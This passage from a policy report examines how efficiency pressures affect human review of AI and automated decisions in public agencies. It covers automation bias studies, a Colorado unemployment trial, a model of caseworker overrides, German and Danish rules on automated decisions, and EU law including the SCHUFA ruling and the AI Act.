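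Nava's chatbot, which inspired the study, answered 85 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly but only 76 percent of a smaller set that required a written answer. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers in a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles tended to use the chatbot less over time, and that successful adoption needed continuing support from their organisations.

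### Unemployment claims in Colorado

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, came closer to a real agency by working with Colorado's labour department, which decides unemployment claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why the worker left, an adjudicator has to write follow-up questions to one or both. Many adjudicators keep their own lists of standard questions, which they copy and edit to suit the case.

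The researchers built a tool to draft the questions. It suggested topics, the adjudicator picked some or added her own, and a language model wrote questions that she could edit or delete. Claimants' records could not leave the department's computers, so the researchers used a small model that could run there, LLaMA-3 8B, which they trained further on 46,000 examples. Current commercial models are far more capable.

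Eight adjudicators then reworked 200 old claims in which the worker had quit. Each adjudicator alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, and the trial produced 788 drafts. Six senior and quality-control staff compared the drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

The Colorado trial measured time directly from the software, unlike the British asylum pilot. All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but it saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance. Reviewers did not significantly prefer the drafts written with its help. Questionnaires became slightly longer, at 4.3 questions instead of 3.8. Adjudicators said the tool helped them finish simple cases quickly, but on complicated ones they lost the time editing the draft.

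The tool looked very different when its drafts were compared with the department's old files. In 54 percent of comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questionnaires that adjudicators had originally sent, and in 31 percent they preferred the originals. They also preferred the drafts that adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial to the originals, by 56 percent to 26. An agency that compared the tool only with its old files would have credited the software with an improvement that its staff achieved without it.

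Magesh and colleagues give three possible reasons why staff did so much better in the trial than in the files. The adjudicators, whom managers had helped select, may have been better than average. They may have taken more care because researchers were watching. Or they may have written better questions because they had no backlog and could see all the relevant information in one place. The trial cannot separate these reasons, but if the last is right, giving staff more time and better-organized information can improve decisions as much as an AI tool can.

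The tool did help two adjudicators, who said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. Their drafts were worse than their colleagues' without the tool, but using it closed the gap. This is promising for an agency that has to train many new people in a crisis, though the evidence comes from two adjudicators.

The tool drafted questions, and the adjudicator decided the claim. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether staff would accept a wrong decision drafted by software, which is the greater risk under an efficiency mandate.

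### Time pressure and the habit of agreeing

Older research from aviation, medicine and the armed forces suggests that busy people check machine advice less. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and explained automation bias in terms of attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their analysis as finding that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when their minds are already occupied. An official with 40 open files fits that description, but neither the Los Angeles study nor the Colorado trial varied participants' workload.

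*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did vary time pressure, in an experiment with medical experts. The experts estimated what share of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, and whether it was above 25 percent, first on their own and later with AI advice, some of it wrong. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of the 25 percent line. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38, which is an automation bias rate of about 7 percent of the 560 estimates.

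Time pressure left the rate of these errors at about 7 percent but seemed to make them larger. After filtering, the researchers had too little data for a proper statistical test, so the result describes only one group of experts. If the pattern holds elsewhere, it would matter more for decisions about amounts, such as benefit calculations, where an official can be wrong by $50 or $500. An asylum claim is either granted or refused, so a larger error matters only if it changes the outcome.

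The comparison may also understate the danger for officials. A pathologist in a hurry still has the whole image in front of her, but an official who relies on a summary may never open the page that contradicts it. A shorter deadline can therefore affect what evidence the official sees as well as how carefully she considers it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools and appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Agencies can change the last of these. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola argues that scarce time and productivity targets push reviewers from scrutiny into routine acceptance, especially when questioning the system seems more trouble than it is worth. He describes his own experiments, in which people who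 received direct answers from AI relied on it more over time and then missed obvious errors when it gave bad advice. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

If that is right, a short pilot makes oversight look better than it will be, because participants are new to the tool and curious about its mistakes. The risk is higher once the tool has been right for several months and managers have raised the targets to match.

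Officials may also hand work over for reasons other than saving effort. In *Why Do Civil Servants Delegate Empathic Engagement with Clients to Artificial Intelligence*, König and Weißmüller asked civil servants to choose between ways of using AI in contacts with clients that normally call for empathy. In their account, civil servants were willing to delegate because they wanted to serve the public (public service motivation), rather than for self-serving efficiency gains. Survey choices may differ from what people do at work, but the result suggests that well-meaning officials can over-delegate too. *Value alignment in the public sector* (2026), an experiment registered in June, varies the management style that frontline officials work under and how managers present AI to them. It may help show how much decisions to delegate depend on the organisation.

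### Overrides as a limited budget

Most of this research treats each override as a separate choice. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) argue in *Budgeting Discretion* that an official can make only a limited number of overrides. Places in a programme run out, supervisors ask questions, and each override takes time. An official who overrides one recommendation may therefore be less able to override another later.

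Their mathematical model is set in homelessness services. In each period, two households need help and there is one place. The standard rule gives it to the worse-off household. Sometimes the caseworker can see that the other household would benefit more, and she may then override the rule. The gain from an override is the difference between the two households' benefits from the place. She has K overrides to use over T periods.

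Suppose she has τ decisions left, including today's, and k overrides. Write V(τ, k) for the total benefit she can expect from that position. The best policy is to override if today's gain is at least

V(τ−1, k) − V(τ−1, k−1).

The threshold is the extra benefit the official could expect in the remaining periods from keeping the override instead of using it. It falls when she has more overrides left, because each is then worth less to her.

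A small example shows how this works. The caseworker has two decisions to make, one today and one tomorrow, and a single override. Half the time the rule already picks the right household and an override would gain nothing. The other half, the gain is one of three equally likely values:

| | Possible gains | Average value of waiting | When she should override today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar gains | 5, 6 or 7 | 3 | Whenever the rule is wrong |
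| A rare large gain | 1, 1 or 16 | 3 | Only for the gain of 16 |

In both rows the average gain from overriding is 6 when the rule is wrong, and the rule is wrong half the time, so the expected gain from waiting is 3. When the gains are similar, all of them are above 3 and the caseworker should override at once, but when most are tiny and a few are huge, she should usually wait. Multiplying all the gains by a thousand would multiply the threshold too, so she would make the same choices. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, in general, how often the best caseworker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on their size.

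They then compared the model with records from St. Louis, where caseworkers placed homeless households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. The records cover 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers had no algorithm to override. So the researchers trained a simple decision tree to predict the usual placement from 34 facts about the household, and counted every departure from its prediction as an override. Some of these "overrides" may be ordinary decisions that the tree was too crude to predict.

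Overrides varied with the number of free places. After a week when more people than usual left transitional housing, caseworkers had 19 percent lower odds of holding back a household that the tree would have placed there. The model predicts this, but one would expect it even without the model, and the researchers treat it only as a consistency check.

They also found more overrides early in the week and early in the federal fiscal year, which begins in October. The odds of an override were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. If caseworkers departed from the usual placement in 20 percent of cases on an ordinary weekday, they would do so in about 24 percent on a Monday. The odds were also 30 percent lower in November and 41 percent lower in December than in October. The model predicts early overrides when gains are similar. But fewer staff work at weekends, and households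 that wait until Monday may be in worse condition, so the tree may predict their placements less well. The researchers say they cannot distinguish these explanations with their data, and they present the calendar pattern as descriptive.

The model is still useful for thinking about mandates, because officials in many agencies are short of time. If overriding a recommendation takes an hour, including the written reasons, an official with three spare hours a week can override three times. If a new target leaves her one spare hour, she can override once, and should save it for the worst mistake she expects to see. A tighter target would lower the number of corrections but raise their average importance. This outcome is more hopeful than automation bias, because the official would still catch the worst errors.

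The model assumes that a caseworker can see, without any effort, how much an override would gain. Many officials could not do this. An official with a machine-drafted decision has to read the file to find out, and the target leaves no time for that. The Los Angeles caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from a poor one, so they would not have known where to use their overrides.

### The cost of a shorter review

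In this invented example, which compares review time with missed errors, software drafts 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and an official reviews each one. Reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors when they have 30 minutes per file and 20 percent when they have 5. The last row assumes that the agency can identify 200 risky files containing 40 of the 50 errors, and that reviewers spend 30 minutes on each of those files and 5 minutes on each of the rest.

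| Review | Staff time | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 0 | 50 |
| 5 minutes per file | 83 hours | 10 | 40 |
| 30 minutes per file | 500 hours | 40 | 10 |
| 30 minutes for 200 risky files, 5 for the rest | 167 hours | 34 | 16 |

Five-minute reviews take 8.3 hours per error caught, and half-hour reviews take 12.5. A manager who counted errors caught per hour would choose the shorter reviews, although they leave four times as many people with a wrong decision.

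Lengthening each review from 5 minutes to 30 takes 417 more hours of staff time and catches 30 more errors. If an hour of staff time costs $40, each additional error costs about $560 to find. A family wrongly refused $400 a month in food assistance for six months loses $2,400, so the longer review is worth it if most errors are of that kind. But only the $560 appears in the agency's budget, so an agency under pressure to save money has a reason to choose the shorter review anyway.

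Short reviews can also add mistakes, as the bail study suggests. If the hurried reviewers wrongly change 1% of the 950 correct decisions, they add 9 or 10 errors while fixing 10. The agency would spend 83 hours on review and have about as many errors as before.

Targeted review does well in this example because the agency knows which files are risky. Identifying those files is hard and can go wrong, as it did with the Dutch risk model. Eight hundred people would also receive a decision that somebody had looked at for only five minutes.

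### Remedies for too much trust and too little

The most popular remedy is to have the software explain its output. In the police experiment, explanations had no significant effect on trust, although the researchers note that a larger sample might reveal a small one. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, chiefly when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and when people have a reason to check. A page reference in an interview summary would probably meet the first condition, but a paragraph on how the model weighs its inputs probably would not.

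Gosciak and colleagues discuss several other remedies without testing them. Earlier research found that warnings about a chatbot's limits had little effect, and such warnings may make people distrust correct answers too. Showing how confident the software is may improve trust, but it may not improve accuracy if people and software tend to make the same mistakes. Exact quotations from the policy manual would let caseworkers check the rule themselves if they have time. The researchers also suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as eligibility.

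Another approach is to have officials decide before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two related designs on 199 online participants, none of them officials. Compared with ordinary explanations, the three designs taken together made participants less likely to accept wrong AI suggestions, but participants rated the most effective designs worst. Staff will probably dislike the procedure, particularly if it makes them miss their targets.

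People who decide before seeing the advice can still be misled by it. The medical experts all made their own estimates first and still gave up 38 correct ones. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it is unclear whether the rate would otherwise have been higher. Deciding first may also lead officials to accept advice that agrees with them and dismiss the rest, as the Dutch police officers tended to do. The procedure would then protect against automation bias but encourage selective adherence. It also takes up most of the time the software was supposed to save, so an agency would more realistically use it for a random sample of cases.

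An agency can also plant known errors among the drafts and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports do something similar when X-ray software inserts pictures of weapons into images of harmless bags. Because the agency knows the right answers in advance, it learns more than it would from an override rate. Polish clerks changed fewer than 1 percent of profiles, but nobody could tell from that rate alone how many of the others were right.

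A small number of false drafts can show whether review is working. If an agency put 20 among the 1,000 in the example, reviewers who catch 80 percent of mistakes would find about 16, and those who catch 20 percent would find about 4. At 5 minutes each, the extra files would take less than two hours to review. Reviewers who know that some drafts are false also have a reason to keep looking for mistakes.

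The planted errors have to resemble the ones the software makes. A reviewer who spots a wrong date of birth in seconds may still miss a summary that has merged two arrests into one. If managers use the results to discipline individuals, reviewers may start to reject anything unusual, which would harm applicants with complicated but truthful stories. Before the letters go out, somebody must also remove every false draft that the reviewers missed.

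## German and Danish law on which decisions may be automated

In the experiments, a person could reject the software's advice. A legislature can also decide in advance which decisions software may make on its own, as Germany did in 2017 and Denmark in 2018. Lawyers in both countries start from the view that a computer should not exercise discretion. German law therefore rules out full automation where an official has discretion, while the Danish parliament agreed to draft new laws so that officials need less discretion. When the two countries adopted these approaches, agencies mostly automated fixed rules and made little use of modern AI.

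### The German conditions

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, lets an agency issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the agency has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). An agency has discretion (*Ermessen*) when the law lets it choose what to do, typically with the word "may". A margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) is room to make judgments, such as grading an exam answer, that courts review only to a limited extent.

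German agencies cannot choose for themselves what to automate, because automation needs a legal provision. *Germany*, a survey of the country's rules on automated decisions (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer 2026), describes this as one of the section's purposes. Michigan's unemployment agency made that choice itself when it asked its contractors to automate as much as possible.

Germany has separate procedural codes for tax, social security and general administration. A 2016 tax reform allowed tax offices to fully automate assessments and added parallel but differently worded rules to the other two codes.

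| | General administration | Tax | Social security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Section 35a, Administrative Procedure Act | Section 155(4), Tax Code | Section 31a, Social Code, Book X |
| What software may decide alone | Decisions that a legal provision opens to automation | Tax assessments and related credits and prepayments | Administrative decisions in general |
| When a person must decide | Whenever the agency has discretion or a margin of assessment | When the individual case gives a reason for it | When the individual case gives a reason for it |

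Under the general rule, whether a decision may be automated depends on how the statute is written, whereas under the tax and social security rules it depends on the individual case. A tax official must step in if a return is unusual, even when the law leaves no choice about the result. Tax offices rely partly on risk software with secret criteria to identify unusual returns.

### Where the line falls for a broadcasting fee

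German households pay a fixed fee for public broadcasting. Since 2020, a treaty between the federal states has allowed the broadcasters to issue fee notices automatically if doing so involves no discretion or margin of assessment, according to Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*.

When a man moves into a flat where nobody pays the broadcasting fee, a computer can send him the bill, because the decision depends only on the address and the amount. He may then reply that he has lost his job and ask to pay in instalments. If the broadcaster "may" agree under the rules, a person must answer him.

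The broadcaster has no discretion under a rule that it "must" exempt people in particular hardship, and a court can fully review whether an applicant's situation counts as hardship. Section 35a therefore does not clearly exclude a computer from deciding, although a programmer would struggle to define hardship. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer make the same point about the phrase "prevailing public interest". They would prefer to read the section as excluding such decisions too, but find no support for this in its legislative history.

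The section therefore protects only the discretion that a statute already grants. Under the "all or nothing" reading of the Dutch childcare benefit act, which had no hardship clause, officials had no choice about the amount. Such a decision could pass the German test if a legal provision allowed automation. Even a finding that a claimant intended to mislead an agency might pass, because courts can fully review questions of intent. The test depends on how lawmakers wrote the rule, which is a poor guide to how much harm a wrong decision does.

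### Facts that the computer did not ask for

German agencies have a general duty to investigate the facts of each case, including those that favour the citizen. When lawmakers added section 35a, they also required agencies that use automatic systems to consider relevant facts that a person reports but the system would have missed. Michigan's online fraud questionnaire, with its multiple-choice answers, would have been hard to reconcile with this requirement.

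The tax code has the clearest procedure for getting such facts to a person. An official takes over a return if the risk software flags it, staff pick it for a random check, or the taxpayer asks for this in a special field. A woman whose former employer reported her severance pay twice can explain this in the field, and an official has to read it. The other two codes do not specify how a citizen can get a person to look at their case, so the duty depends on each agency setting up a way to do so. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer accept this difference because procedures outside tax vary too much for one strict rule.

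The consequences of breaking section 35a are also fairly weak. Most scholars think that an automated decision without the necessary legal provision is unlawful but still takes effect unless somebody challenges it. A court may disregard the breach if it clearly made no difference to the outcome. If a computer decides a matter that required discretion, the defect is more serious and the decision may be void. To challenge either kind of decision, the citizen first has to find out that no person was involved.

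### Why protecting discretion may lead lawmakers to remove it

Suppose an agency receives 200,000 applications a year for a school travel grant, which it may pay to families in difficulty. At 20 minutes each, deciding them takes about 67,000 hours, the work of roughly 42 full-time officials. The agency cannot automate the decisions while the law gives it discretion. If the legislature replaces "families in difficulty" with an income limit and requires payment to everyone below it, software can decide every application. The rule against automating discretionary decisions was meant to keep officials' judgment, but it makes that judgment the only legal obstacle to a large saving.

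The argument is sound within its limits, but there is little German evidence for it. Fully automated decisions are still rare, and the usual examples, broadcasting fees and vehicle registration, already suited fixed rules. Abolishing discretion also requires an open vote, whereas Dutch student grant officers lost theirs without any debate.

Section 35a covers only decisions made with no human involvement, and German law does little to restrict software that makes recommendations. An agency short of staff can therefore save time without a change to the statute by having software propose decisions for an official to approve. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that this can lead to automation bias. For German agencies this is probably a greater risk than full automation, because it requires no new law and can happen without anyone outside the agency knowing.

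An agency can also narrow its own discretion with internal guidelines. If the guidelines leave officials only one answer, full automation may be lawful, though scholars regard this as a borderline case.

Bavaria went further. Its Digital Act of 2022 allows full automation without the limits in section 35a, but requires agencies to check their decision-making algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness. Agencies must also offer non-digital advice and hearings and make their contact details easy to find. Being able to reach an official by phone may help the man with the broadcasting bill more than a ban that depends on whether the law says "may" or "must".

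### German changes in 2026

The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, amended the Administrative Procedure Act in May 2026 but did not change section 35a. According to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), the amendments make electronic communication the norm and revise the rules on deemed approval, under which an application counts as granted if the agency does not decide in time. The agency normally has three months from the day the file is complete, and it can extend this period once for a difficult case.

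The German federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026) reported in June that it was working to make deemed approval the rule instead of the exception. This would be an unusual efficiency mandate, because the applicant would benefit when the agency missed its deadline. It would also produce decisions that neither a person nor a computer had considered. An agency worried about approving a dangerous project by default would have a strong reason to let software read the files first.

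The interior ministry also drafted a bill in June on the use of AI in migration administration, which would amend the Asylum Act. The Bundesministerium des Innern's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026) estimates that the administration will have no compliance costs. This suggests that the ministry does not expect to need more staff to check the software's output.

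### Denmark's agreement on digital-ready legislation

The Danish approach grew out of a failed computer system for collecting debts to public authorities. According to the finance ministry's *Enkle regler, mindre bureaukrati* (2017), the system, EFI, went live in 2013 after several delays. It collected some debts unlawfully, and the government stopped all of the system's automatic collection two years later. The ministry blamed faulty data and a complicated law with special rules for different kinds of debt. According to Olsen's *Leveraging the process of legislative drafting as a stepping stone*, the project started in 2005, and the decision to begin again, this time with the legislation, came in 2017.

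The ministry concluded that lawmakers should consider the software before they pass the law. It also set a savings target of 1 billion kroner in 2020 and 3 billion in 2025. It equated this with about 7.5 million working hours a year, or roughly 4,700 full-time posts. The target was an efficiency mandate for the people who write laws, set before anyone had decided which rules to simplify.

In January 2018 all parties in the Danish parliament endorsed the government's *Agreement on digital-ready legislation*. From July that year, new laws had to follow seven principles as far as possible. They should contain simple rules, support digital communication, allow automated processing, reuse common concepts and data, keep data secure, use shared public IT systems and help prevent fraud and errors.

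The third principle, on automated processing, affects discretion most. It favours objective criteria, which anyone can check without judgment. The parties exempted cases that need professional discretion, such as child welfare. A ministry that departs from a principle must explain why in the notes to the bill. Germany requires a legal provision before a computer can decide a case, whereas a Danish ministry may have to justify leaving the decision to officials.

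The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Guidance on digital-ready legislation* (2018) provides the best evidence that reserving discretionary decisions for officials can lead lawmakers to remove discretion from the law. The agency tells drafters that, as a general rule, software may decide only on strictly objective criteria, much as in Germany. If a law requires discretion, drafters can have an official exercise it and automate the rest, or they can consider changing the law. In its checklist, the agency asks whether they have looked for wording that would "minimise discretion and discretionary assessments", but also whether officials will still use their judgment where citizens' rights require it.

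### From "majority of the year" to 250 days

The agency illustrates an objective criterion by contrasting "majority of the year", which is open to interpretation, with "more than 250 calendar days per year", which a computer can check. The two differ in meaning, since 183 days is already most of a year. The agency does not present one as a translation of the other, but the contrast shows that rewording a rule for clarity can also change who qualifies.

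Drafters can avoid some of the harm by turning existing practice into fixed criteria for ordinary cases and leaving the rest, which the agency calls a residual group, to an official. The table shows three versions of an invented residence condition for a benefit. In the last version, people with more than 250 days of residence always qualify, those with fewer than 100 never do, and an official decides the cases in between.

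| Days in Denmark | "Majority of the year" | "More than 250 days" | Fixed criteria with a residual group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies automatically |
| 200 | Probably qualifies | Refused | Official decides |
| 170, after three months in a hospital abroad | Open to argument | Refused | Official decides |
| 20 | Refused | Refused | Refused automatically |

The last version keeps most of the saving if few people fall between the two limits. But a ministry that has promised to free staff hours will want this middle group to be small, and it can shrink the group by moving the limits.

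### Laws that Denmark wrote for automation

In 2019 Denmark tightened its environmental zones, the city areas that older diesel vehicles may enter only with a particle filter, and extended the rules to vans. The industry wanted to get rid of the windscreen sticker that showed compliance, and Parliament allowed cameras to read number plates and compare them with the vehicle register. Because a camera can identify the vehicle but not the driver, Parliament also shifted liability to the owner, even when someone else was driving, unless that driver accepts responsibility. According to the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021), this made enforcement almost fully automatic.

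Under a Danish scheme from August 2020, parliament decided to give 1,000 kroner to everyone who had received certain public benefits that April, about 2.2 million people. A public body identified the recipients from official registers and paid them without waiting for applications. People left out because of a register error could apply. There is good reason to automate such a scheme, because mistakes only lose the state some money and delay payment to a few people.

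Debt collection is a harder case. After EFI failed, parliament let the tax ministry apply standard assumptions when there was reasonable doubt about the recorded data on a debt, and it postponed the date on which old debts expired. Without these changes, the ministry would have had to check several million debts by hand or give up much of the money. Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on a standard assumption, but its ministers never asked parliament to approve it. The Danish assumptions applied to debts that an authority had already recorded, whereas Robodebt's averaging created new ones. But a standard assumption can still be wrong about a particular person, and a debtor who disagrees needs somebody to hear the objection.

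Another Danish law abolished the hearing that debtors would normally get before the tax authority deducted a debt from money it owed them. The agency cites this law in its guidance as a model for drafters. The tax authority made almost 900,000 such deductions in 2012, worth about 6.2 billion kroner. The tax tribunal ruled on 132 complaints that year and upheld four, at least in part. Lawmakers took the low number as support for abolishing the hearing and created a quick procedure that gives the authority 14 days to respond to a complaint.

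A low number of complaints is weak evidence that the decisions were right, as the unseen fraud notices in Michigan showed. A debtor who does not understand a deduction may not complain either. The figures also come from the year before EFI went live. A random check of deductions would have been much better evidence.

### The Danish case for objective rules

Supporters argue that objective rules give citizens faster answers and let them see in advance what they are entitled to. DANSK IT, an association for IT professionals, says that discretion brings chance and unpredictability into decisions. Land registration supports the point about speed, since software now handles about 83 percent of applications, mostly within seconds. About 100 staff deal with the rest, and the finance ministry credits the change with freeing about 200 posts.

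The Danish method also gives elected politicians the choices that Bovens and Zouridis saw passing to system designers. If parliament writes 250 days into the law, members can object to the number before it affects anyone, and a journalist can ask why they chose it. This is an advantage over a vague statute that programmers interpret in private.

However, the government promised the time saved to more than one group, though each hour can go to only one of them. The 2018 agreement promises specialists more time for complex cases, such as those of marginalised citizens. The finance ministry's paper suggests that the hours could go to core services such as health and care for the elderly.

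### Hard cases and what the evaluation found

The finance ministry acknowledged in 2017 that fixed criteria may not cover every situation and that unusual cases could receive "unreasonable treatment". It proposed a catch-all category for them, possibly with manual handling. It also warned that a programming mistake repeats in every case until someone corrects it.

Supplements to the Danish state pension show what citizens could lose through automation. The basic pension depends on age, citizenship and residence, which registers can confirm. Some supplements require an official to judge a pensioner's whole financial situation, because politicians wanted to help the poorest pensioners without paying everyone. A fixed income limit would be easy to automate, but it would exclude a widow whose income is just above the limit and whose heating bill has doubled.

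The think tank Justitia raised the question of general criteria for when objective rules should replace discretion. In a 2018 reply published by the Folketinget, the Danish parliament, the responsible minister wrote that this was a political decision, and that the guidance would include most of Justitia's other points. Parliament therefore protects discretion bill by bill, and people with unusual problems depend on the drafters of each bill to anticipate their cases.

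A small secretariat in the digital agency checks bills against the principles. It commented on 218 of the 519 bills in the first two parliamentary sessions. Of the bills it received, the share that followed the automation principle rose from 9 to 31 percent, while the share to which the principle was relevant rose only from 46 to 52 percent. Compliance among the relevant bills therefore rose from about one in five to three in five.

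The secretariat had little time to ask about hard cases. Ministries were supposed to send it their bills six weeks before public consultation, but in the second session only 10 of 100 arrived on time, partly because of an election. Officials also told the evaluators that politicians had often settled the main points before drafting began.

Half of the interest groups and researchers surveyed thought that the scheme had helped, at least to some extent, to make digitisation respect citizens' legal rights, while a third saw little or no such effect. The senior officials interviewed were more positive, but the percentages suggest that only seven or eight of them answered. These are the opinions of people who work with legislation, and they do not show what happened to hard cases. That would require comparing decisions before and after a law changed, especially for people who narrowly missed the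 new criteria.

In the 2023–24 session, parties in the Folketinget agreed to examine whether the scheme should pay more attention to what bills mean for citizens and businesses. One practical step would be to require each ministry to estimate how many people who now qualify would be excluded by its fixed criteria. Ministries already have to predict how a bill will affect IT systems, and old case files contain much of the information needed for this estimate.

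## European and British tests of real human involvement

The German and Danish rules govern decisions that software makes alone. Many agencies instead keep a person at the end of the process, as the Polish and Austrian job centres did. The legal question is then whether that person took a real part in the decision or only signed it. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024 both bear on this question. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and rewrote the relevant part in 2025.

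Suppose an official decides applications for housing support, and a machine-learning system reads each one and recommends granting or refusing it. She has about five minutes per file and follows the recommendation in 99 percent of cases. Whether the law treats her as the person who decides depends on where she works and on facts other than how often she agrees with the system.

### The ban in Article 22

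Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of housing support clearly does. The article allows three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
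- The person has given explicit consent.

Public agencies mostly need the exception for decisions that a law authorises. Consent is a weak basis for them, since someone who needs a payment from the agency can hardly refuse. Even when an exception applies, the person must be able to reach a human, give their side and contest the decision. The agency must also tell people about the automated decision and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or religion.

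All these duties apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An agency avoids them if an official takes a real part in each decision, so agencies have a legal as well as a political reason to say that staff decide.

The largest fine so far under Article 22 concerns software that acted without human involvement. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000, mainly because its systems had blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The French regulator CNIL cites the "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The company denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report on Euronext's website.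 If the courts accept that people reviewed some of these cases, they may have to decide how thorough a review must be.

### The SCHUFA ruling

The leading judgment on that question comes from a dispute about a loan. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and sells them to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of the method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

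The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. In CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided that December, the judges held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it. They reached this result by checking three conditions:

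| Condition in Article 22 | How the Court applied it to the score |
|---|---|
| There is a decision | The word is broad enough to include calculating a probability |
| It rests solely on automated processing | Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling |
| It has a legal or similarly significant effect | According to the Wiesbaden court, a poor score led banks to refuse in almost all cases |

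The judges were concerned that companies could otherwise avoid the law by dividing the work. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would have made no decision and would not have to explain the score. The bank would have made the decision but could not explain the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Dutch benefits staff could not explain the risk model's selections either.

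The Court also ruled that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. An agency therefore cannot wait for complaints before checking whether it complies. This matters because an applicant who receives a letter signed by an official has no reason to suspect that software made the decision.

### How the ruling applies to an official

The ruling sets no percentage or minimum time, so its application to the housing official is uncertain. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for commentary on constitutional law, the result depends on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* treats the involvement of people at the bank as irrelevant because they followed the score almost every time.

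A public agency also usually runs the software and signs the decision itself, unlike SCHUFA and its clients, which divide these tasks. The applicant then knows who is responsible, which weakens the argument about dividing the work. Austria's highest administrative court nevertheless thought the ruling could apply to an employment service whose own advisers had the final say.

The Court asked how often a poor score led to a refusal, which the 99 percent figure does not measure. The table shows three ways the housing official could follow 990 of 1,000 recommendations.

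| Refusals the system recommends | Refusals she changes to grants | Grants she changes to refusals | Share of recommended refusals she follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 50% |

If she follows every recommended refusal, she is acting much like the banks. If she reverses half of them, a court could hardly say that the system determines who is refused support, even though her overall agreement rate is the same in both cases. An agency that reports only the overall rate leaves out how often officials follow recommended refusals, which is the figure that matters most under the ruling.

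As in the Polish job centres, we cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether she relies on the system, but the five minutes she has per file help to show it. At 250 words a minute, she can read about 1,250 words, or roughly three pages, which is enough for a short form and a payslip. If a typical file has forty pages, she cannot have formed her own view of most of it, and a court would have good reason to find that she draws strongly on the recommendation. This is a prediction, since the Court of Justice has not ruled on an official like her.

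According to PPC Land, the Dutch data protection authority's March 2025 draft on what counts as real involvement would require reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and to use that authority when warranted. But a reviewer who has seen only three pages of a forty-page file may not know when an override is warranted. In April 2026 the authority opened another consultation, on the right to an explanation of automated decisions, which would help applicants find out whether an override was warranted in their case.

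The ruling is harder to apply to software that only chooses which files to check. The Dutch risk model did not recommend refusing anyone. A court might still treat the selection as a decision if it stopped a family's payments, but if it only led to a closer review, Article 22 would probably not apply. A biased selection could still break other rules, as the nationality indicator did.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

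The AI Act regulates AI systems and the agencies that use them, mostly before anyone makes a decision with those systems. Its rules on human oversight apply only to uses it classes as high-risk. For public agencies, these include deciding who qualifies for essential benefits and services, withdrawing or reclaiming benefits, and examining applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. They also include several uses by police, border authorities and courts, but not ordinary tax assessment.

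The Act would probably have covered the Dutch risk model, which learned from examples. It would probably not have covered Poland's points system or Robodebt's income averaging, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people.

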